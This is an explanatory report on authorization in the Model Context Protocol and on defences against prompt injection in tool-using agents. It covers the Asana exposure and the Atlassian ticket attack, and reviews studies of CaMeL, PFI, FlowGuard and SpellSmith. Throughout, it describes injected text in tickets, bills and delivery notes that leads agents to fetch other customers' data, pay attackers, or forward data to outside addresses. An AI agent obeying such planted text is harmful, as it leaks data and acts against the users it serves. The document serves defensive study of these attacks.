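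The July 2026 changes deal mainly with clients that use several authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, the attacker controls one of these servers and tricks the client into sending it an authorization code issued by an honest one. PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends its PKCE secret along with the code. The client must now record which authorization server it expects a response from and check that the response names the same server. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another.

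The comparison only works if the honest authorization server includes its name. The standard recommends including it but doesn't require it. According to the draft of the next version of the Model Context Protocol, a future revision is expected to make it mandatory. The protocol's blog says the next release is due on March 30, 2027, but the draft doesn't guarantee the change by then.

New rules also take time to reach running servers. In January 2026, two months after the November version came out, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) described the June 2025 version as the more widely implemented of the two. Someone who connects to a server today can't assume it follows the July rules.

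### Required, advised and optional

Standards use "must" for requirements and "should" for advice that developers can set aside if they have a good reason. The main rules divide as follows:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Use authorization at all | Optional |
| Follow the OAuth rules if a network server uses authorization | Advised |
| Client names the server it wants a token for | Required |
| Server rejects tokens meant for other services | Required |
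| Server never forwards the client's token | Required |
| Proxy gets consent for each client | Required |
| Client checks the sender's name if the response includes it | Required |
| Authorization server includes its name | Advised |
| Client requests only the scopes it needs | Advised |
| Authorization server issues short-lived tokens | Advised |

The first two rows weaken all the others, because a server with no login, or one that uses a fixed API key, can comply with the standard without checking any token's audience. This is reasonable for some servers, such as a public weather service that needs no login. But a buyer who knows only that a server complies with MCP knows little about how it handles credentials, and would have to ask which parts of the authorization rules it implements.

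A developer can test most of the required rules. For example, it is easy to send a server a token for another service and see whether the server refuses it. The standard only gives advice about how narrow a scope should be, probably because that depends on the work. But once an agent has been misled, scopes matter more than the other rules.

### Asana's customers and one another's data

Asana, a project management software company, launched an MCP server on May 1, 2025. Jessica Lyons reported in The Register that the company discovered a vulnerability on June 4 and took the server offline from June 5 to 17. Asana told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the server. The company estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The data could include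 tasks, comments and uploaded files.

No outside attacker caused the exposure. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes the tool as "leaking data for a month", which is a stronger claim than Asana made. Asana's wording leaves open whether any customer saw another's data.

Lyons notes that Asana's incident report doesn't explain the coding error, so nobody outside the company can tell which rule would have prevented it. An audience check alone could not have kept the customers apart, because both customers' tokens would properly name Asana's server. The server has to separate its users after it accepts their tokens, everywhere it stores or retrieves data. This invented example shows how easily that can go wrong when a server saves answers to reuse them:

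```python
# Unsafe: one user can receive another user's saved answer
answer = saved_answers.get(question)

# Safe: each user has separate saved answers
answer = saved_answers.get((user_id, question))
```

Both versions work in a test with one user. As in Quarkslab's fix, the server in the second version must take `user_id` from the token it has checked, not from an argument.

SANS's *NewsBites* quotes Asana as saying it reset every connection to the server, so users had to reconnect by hand. A company might do this to clear connections tied to the wrong customer, but it is also a sensible precaution after many other kinds of bug.

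The June 2025 version of the standard appeared the day after Asana's server came back online. It requires servers to "take all necessary steps to ensure no data is returned to unauthorized parties". That covers Asana's failure but gives developers no method for preventing it. When a server keeps information between calls, the current guidance recommends storing it under the user's ID, which would prevent the mistake in the example.

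The exposure seems to have been limited to data within the MCP user's permissions, according to Asana's disclosure as quoted in UpGuard (2025). "MCP user" presumably means the user whose data leaked, since a stranger has no permissions in another company's projects. A project that none of a company's MCP users could open should therefore have stayed private.

### A valid token used for the attacker's purpose

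Suppose the furniture shop's order server follows every rule, both required and advised. An employee asks why order 1182 is late, and the customer's delivery note leads the model to request another buyer's address. The client attaches the employee's token to the call. Nothing in these rules makes the server reject the call, because the token names the order server as its audience, hasn't expired, and carries the scope for reading customer contacts, which the employee approved for this client.

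An access token can record who granted access, to which program, for which service and with which scopes. It doesn't record what prompted each request, so the server can't tell whether a request came from the employee's question or the customer's note. MCP's rules separate the authority of different services and different client programs, but here one program holds one token, and the confusion is between text from two people in the same prompt.

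Willison (2025) describes Cato CTRL's demonstration of this pattern against Atlassian's MCP server. The researchers posed as an outside customer and filed a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee used an AI feature on the ticket, the instructions ran with the employee's internal privileges, and private data could end up in the attacker's ticket. An audience check would not have stopped the attack, because the employee was entitled to use the server.

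*MCP's Auth Hardening*, by Tigera, which sells network security software, calls the July changes worthwhile but lists what they leave out, including agent identity, delegation and per-request authorization. Servers already have to check the token on every request, but the standard doesn't provide a way to decide whether a particular action suits the task. Run-time policy checks try to do this. Adding a "purpose" field to each call wouldn't be enough if the model filled it in, because the delivery note could influence that too. The purpose would have to be fixed before the model read the note.

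### How far narrow scopes limit the loss

Defenders of the rules can reply that a token can be useful without recording a purpose. To find out why an order is late, the assistant needs the orders and deliveries tables. If the employee's token has scopes for only those two, the server will refuse a request for a buyer's address, whoever prompted it, and the assistant can still explain the delay. Dropping the assistant's privileges to those of the note's author would also have protected the address, but the assistant couldn't have answered the question.

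Per-user tokens also limit the damage, because a misled agent can reach only what its user is allowed to see. The benefit is smaller when that user is an administrator.

Narrow scopes are hard to maintain. When a call needs an extra scope, the standard advises the client to request it together with all the scopes it requested before, so that the user doesn't lose access partway through a job. An agent that starts the morning with two scopes may have six by the afternoon, and a note with malicious instructions that arrives then can get the agent to use them all. The request for a new scope gives the user a chance to notice something odd, but the user approves a kind of access, such as reading contacts, rather than the particular call that needed it.

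The July version also has a feature outside its authorization rules that could help. A server can now answer a call by asking for more input, and the client repeats the call with the user's reply. In the release announcement, Supabase's head of product says this will let Supabase's tools confirm "a query that would delete data". The server still relies on the client to show the question to a person.

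Scopes also do nothing about an injection bug if they stop at the MCP server. The shop's tool exposes three tables, but its database account can read 40:

| Token's scopes | Server's access to the database | Tables within reach, no bug | Tables within reach, SQL injection bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tables | Shared account | 3 | 40 |
| Orders and deliveries | Shared account | 2 | 40 |
| Orders and deliveries | Separate token with the same two-table limit | 2 | 2 |

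In the second row, the MCP server checks the scopes before it runs the tool, then logs in to the database with the shared account. A misled agent can make a permitted call to the orders tool and use the bug to read the other 38 tables. The database never receives the token, so it can't enforce the token's limits. In the third row, the server exchanges the employee's token for one that the database accepts, and the database refuses access to anything beyond the two tables. The ban on passthrough requires a separate credential for the back end but doesn't require that credential to be narrow, so the shared account in the second row satisfies it.

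## Designs that limit what a misled agent can do

A server that follows every MCP authorization rule can identify whose token came with a call, but not whether a customer's delivery note prompted the call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat this as a failure of authorization and not only of the model. Their review of 89 sources describes prompt injection as a way for text from a tool to cause actions under the user's authority.

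Surapani and colleagues propose judging each tool call against two records. One shows who passed authority to whom, from the employee through the company and the agent to the tool. The other shows where the content behind the call came from. In the furniture shop, the first record would show that the employee may read customers' addresses, and the second would show that the request for an address came from a delivery note. Surapani and colleagues offer requirements for designers rather than a tested system, but other researchers have built and tested versions of the second record.

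### CaMeL: write the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the data that tools return. It writes the whole job as a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value. In simplified form:

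```python
order = read_order("1182")
reason = quarantined_model("Why is this order late?", order)
show_employee(reason)
```

If the delivery note contains a request for another buyer's address, the quarantined model may try to comply, but it has no way to fetch the address. It can still put false information into `reason`, but it can't add a line to the program. As with Hardy's capabilities, ordinary code keeps the different parties' inputs apart.

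A false value can still do harm. If the program sends a message to an email address taken from the note, the attacker chooses the recipient without changing the program. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the labels against a policy written by a developer and allows or refuses the call. The shop's policy could block sending order data to an address that came from a delivery note.

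Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their system maps every path the program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as a refund without approval. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planning model, which tries again. Checking beforehand avoids abandoning a job halfway through. However, the map simplifies loops, which can make a safe plan look unsafe.

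### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested CaMeL and nine other defences against an attacker who adapts. For each target, a model wrote an injection, learned only how often it worked, and revised it over six rounds. The agents had 57 banking, messaging and travel tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. These are some of the results for the model GPT-4o-mini:

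| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that look like injections | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to a list based on the user's request | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive arguments that came from untrusted text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
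| CaMeL | Plans before reading data | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard illustrates why a perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a detector will stop adapted ones. In one test, the adapted injection was a bill stating that the payee's account had changed. No sentence in the bill looked like an instruction to an AI, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

CaMeL let through at most 1.8% of attacks on any of the five models in the main comparison. It also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of them. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the share of tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 38.6%.

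*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main results, whereas GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. CaMeL also let through no attacks, but this is weak evidence of security because it never finished a task. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to CaMeL's fixed program, and point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a change of plan. The setup may explain some of the failures, though. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies for each set of tasks.

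### Agents that give instructions to other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but developers often have a coordinating agent pass work to specialised ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL separately on a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, without the optional policies. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

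The coordinator and the database agent followed their original plans, because their planning models never received the planted text. But the coordinator's program then included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added the email to its program.

The researchers' fix splits each request in two. The instruction can't include anything that came from a tool, and the data travels separately and is hidden from the receiving planning model. This applies the idea behind parameterised queries to messages between agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without a defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with the fix. However, the attacks were static, and none succeeded against one of the models, GPT-5.5, even without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues also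 acknowledge a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can leave a value labelled as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it.

On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The fix lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. Most failures happened because the program had no branch for information that came up during the task. Ilia Shumailov, one of the researchers, also worked on CaMeL, but the team reports its failures plainly.

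### Prompt Flow Integrity: decide step by step, and ask

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a design, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), that lets the agent change its plan as it works. A trusted agent chooses each action but sees untrusted text only as a label, such as `#DATA0`. It can pass the label to a tool, or ask a second agent to read the text and extract a date or a name, which also comes back as a label. The second agent has its own access token, which by default permits nothing.

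PFI requires the user's approval before untrusted data affects an action that the second agent couldn't take. If the shop's assistant were about to email part of a delivery note, the employee would see the text, its source and the proposed email. This is better than an ordinary confirmation window, which would show only the email. PFI also requires approval before the trusted agent follows instructions found in a document, such as an installation guide. CaMeL's planning model can't follow such instructions because it never receives the document.

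Kim and colleagues measured the share of tasks an agent completed while resisting attack. On AgentDojo, an ordinary agent did so on 27.84% of tasks and PFI on 55.67%. On a set of operating-system tasks, the figures were 2.63% and 67.79%. No attack on PFI succeeded. A user who approves alerts without reading them would lose much of this protection, which is a serious risk under the default settings because they treat all data as untrusted and so produce many alerts.

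PFI also assumes that every tool works correctly. If the shop's order tool has an SQL injection bug, PFI can warn that an argument came from a customer, but it can't make the query safe.

### Rules that follow the data inside the database

Summers and colleagues enforce their `sanitized` rule by rewriting each query, so agents can still write their own. In effect, their system FlowGuard makes this change:

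```sql
-- The agent's query
SELECT body FROM tickets WHERE status = 'open'

-- The query that runs
SELECT body FROM tickets WHERE status = 'open' AND sanitized
```

FlowGuard drops a result that combines several rows, such as a monthly total, if any of those rows is unchecked. Other policies can hide statistics based on fewer than three people, or allow a status to change only from "created" to "verified". A similar rule could stop an agent from opening a pending ticket too early. It would not have stopped Trend Micro's planted ticket, because the rule covers only changes to existing rows and the attacker inserted that ticket already marked "open".

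With one simple policy in force, FlowGuard added almost no delay to most queries in a standard database benchmark. The benchmark included no attacks. FlowGuard works without changes to the database's own code, so if it parses a query differently from the database, it could have the same weakness as pgAdmin's first fix. It also can't track data after the query returns. Summers and colleagues leave controlling an agent's other tools to future research.

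### Vaults that keep the key from the agent

A credential vault lets an agent use a key without seeing it. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe their company Corvic's vault in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. The agent's code names a connection, such as GitHub. The vault adds the key after the request leaves that code, and only if the request is going to the address set for that connection. The key therefore never enters the prompt, the chat history or code that the model writes.

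In September 2026, the vault passed all 16 checks run by the product's maker. A GitHub request worked, and the key did not appear in the agent's settings or files, or in requests to sites that repeat back whatever they receive. A request through another connection failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, but this exposed nothing. The maker's test was small and did not cover redirects or DNS rebinding, which can bypass the address checks in other servers.

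A key tied to one address would have stopped the Azure server from sending its token to an attacker. It would not have helped in the Supabase demonstration, where the agent used its own login as intended and the stolen keys were stored in a table. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this limit: on their 25-point risk scale, a connection with too many permissions scores 20 without the vault and 15 with it.

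### Warnings in the tool's description

Changing the text that tells the model what a tool does takes much less work. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They first studied 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers, taking 35 from the US National Vulnerability Database and 18 from reports on GitHub.

| Type | Number |
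|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 |
| Path traversal | 9 |
| Unauthorized access | 6 |
| DNS rebinding | 4 |
| SSRF | 3 |
| Code injection | 2 |
| SQL injection | 2 |

Maintainers fixed 41 of the reported flaws, 33 of them as a high priority. They answered another 9 reports without fixing the flaw and ignored 3. Fixes took 37.3 days on average, and the unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days. The average repair changed 204 lines in three or four files, though a few large repairs may inflate that figure. Four of the 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable.

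Only 7% of 1,856 tools in 100 popular servers had a description with any security guidance. Shi and colleagues' system, SpellSmith, uses a tool's name, description and arguments to estimate what could go wrong, then adds a warning to the description. For a tool that reads staff notes, the warning might include an instruction to refuse any name that leads outside the notes folder. SpellSmith can also have the model review each call before sending it.

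The researchers tried 792 attack prompts on GPT-4o. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Tool description | No review | Model reviews the call |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the likely flaw | 6.69% | 0.04% |

A warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as one about the likely flaw, so much of the benefit probably comes from making the model more suspicious in general. The review alone worked better than any description alone. These rates don't measure how often a more suspicious model refuses harmless requests. The attacks came through the user's prompt, so the results are weak evidence about hostile text in a ticket or web page.

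Repairing the code protects a server that strangers can reach better than SpellSmith does, although Shi and colleagues argue that SpellSmith outperforms such repairs because it is about as effective and costs less. An attacker who connects directly, as one could with Apache Pinot's server, sends arguments that no model has reviewed. Even a careful model also lacks facts that the code can check when it opens a file or makes a connection, such as whether `today.txt` is a symbolic link to a private file or whether a courier's domain leads to an internal address.

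A success rate of 0.04% means that about one attempt in 2,500 works, and an attacker can keep filing reworded tickets. A correct check in the tool rejects the same bad path every time. Better descriptions are still worth adding for someone who can't change a server's code or is waiting for a maintainer to fix it.

### One support request through four layers

Suppose the furniture shop rebuilds its support desk with four layers of protection. An employee opens a customer's ticket and asks the assistant why order 1182 is late.

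The first layer is a per-user credential. The MCP server checks that the employee's token was issued for it, then exchanges the token for a database login in her name. That login can read the tickets, orders and deliveries tables but can't change them, and it has no access to the other 37 tables.

Row-level rules in Postgres also let this login see only the rows for customers whose tickets the employee is handling, currently 20 people. The rules identify her by the login itself because injected SQL might be able to change a setting that held her name.

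The third layer is a fixed query. The model can't write SQL. It calls an order tool with one argument, the order number, and the tool runs this:

```sql
SELECT status, expected_date, delay_reason
FROM orders JOIN deliveries USING (order_id)
WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The model supplies the order number, but the shop's program takes the customer number from the open ticket, so the model can't change the customer number. The query returns the reason (a missing door code), and the model drafts a reply.

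The last layer limits where data can go. The reply tool accepts only text, and the server sends it to the customer on the open ticket. A firewall lets the server contact only the database, the login service and the mail service, and the assistant's window doesn't load images from other sites.

Suppose the ticket also contains hidden instructions to look up order 1200, which belongs to someone else. The misled model calls the order tool with "1200". The query finds no order with that number for this customer, so it returns nothing. The employee's permissions might not have blocked the lookup, since order 1200 could belong to another of her 20 customers. Restricting where the agent can send data wouldn't have prevented the leak either, because the attacker is the customer who receives the reply.

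This design lets the assistant use the employee's right to read the deliveries table, but only for the ticket author's own orders. The assistant can still explain the delay, which it could not do with only the author's privileges.

If a developer had joined the order number into the query as text, an attacker could use SQL injection to remove the customer condition. The database login and row-level rules would still limit access, so the attacker could reach the tickets and orders of 20 customers but not the other 37 tables. The reply could then carry that data to the attacker.

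| What goes wrong | Layer that stops or limits it | What the attacker can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Misled agent asks for another customer's order | Fixed query | Nothing |
| Misled agent tries to email a stranger | Reply tool with no recipient argument | Nothing |
| SQL injection bug in the order tool | Employee's login and row-level rules | Data on 20 customers |
| SSRF bug in the server | Firewall | Access to the permitted services only |
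| Misled agent writes a false reply | None | A promise in the shop's name |

The employee could catch a false reply by reading it before it goes out, but a firewall would let it through because email is a permitted route. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about network isolation, since a misled agent that is allowed to send email can put private data in a plausible message.

CaMeL would stop the ticket from triggering the second lookup, but it wouldn't fix the SQL bug. If the plan takes the order number from the ticket, the attacker's text still reaches the tool as an argument. Requiring the quarantined model to return a whole number would keep SQL out of that argument, as would having the tool accept only whole numbers.

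### Do these limits defeat the purpose of an agent?

The support desk can answer only the questions its developers expected. The assistant may have no query for a customer who asks whether two late orders could arrive together. Summers and colleagues criticise fixed queries because developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks need. The AgentDyn results support the same criticism of fixed plans. People often use an agent because they don't know the steps in advance.

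One response is to plan for more possibilities. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that click through programs on a screen, where the next step usually depends on what appears. Their planning model writes branches for likely events, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with 4 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. This kept up to 57% of the strongest models' performance, which is still a large loss. Attackers could also exploit the branches. An advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could get the agent to follow a branch already in the plan and click the attacker's link.

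A stronger reply is that a design can restrict dangerous tool-call arguments and leave the agent's plan free, as ROPE does. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 43.3% of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, compared with 46.7% with no defence, and let through 2.9% of adapted attacks. The drop in completed tasks was larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 36.7% to 25.0%. These figures come from Ma and colleagues, several of whom also designed ROPE, so they need independent testing. But they suggest that a secure design need not score zero on these tasks, as CaMeL did.

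Some requests tell the agent to follow whatever instructions it finds in outside text. One in AgentDojo asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Tracking where each value came from can't determine whether the agent should follow the list, because the user asked it to. Someone has to decide whether to trust the page, and PFI at least asks the user.

The furniture shop can also set different limits for different jobs. Its support assistant reads strangers' messages and mostly answers the same few questions, so the shop can restrict it to fixed queries without losing much. A sales analyst needs to ask questions nobody predicted, so her agent could write its own SQL on a read-only copy of the sales figures, with no customer-written text in it and no tool that sends anything out.
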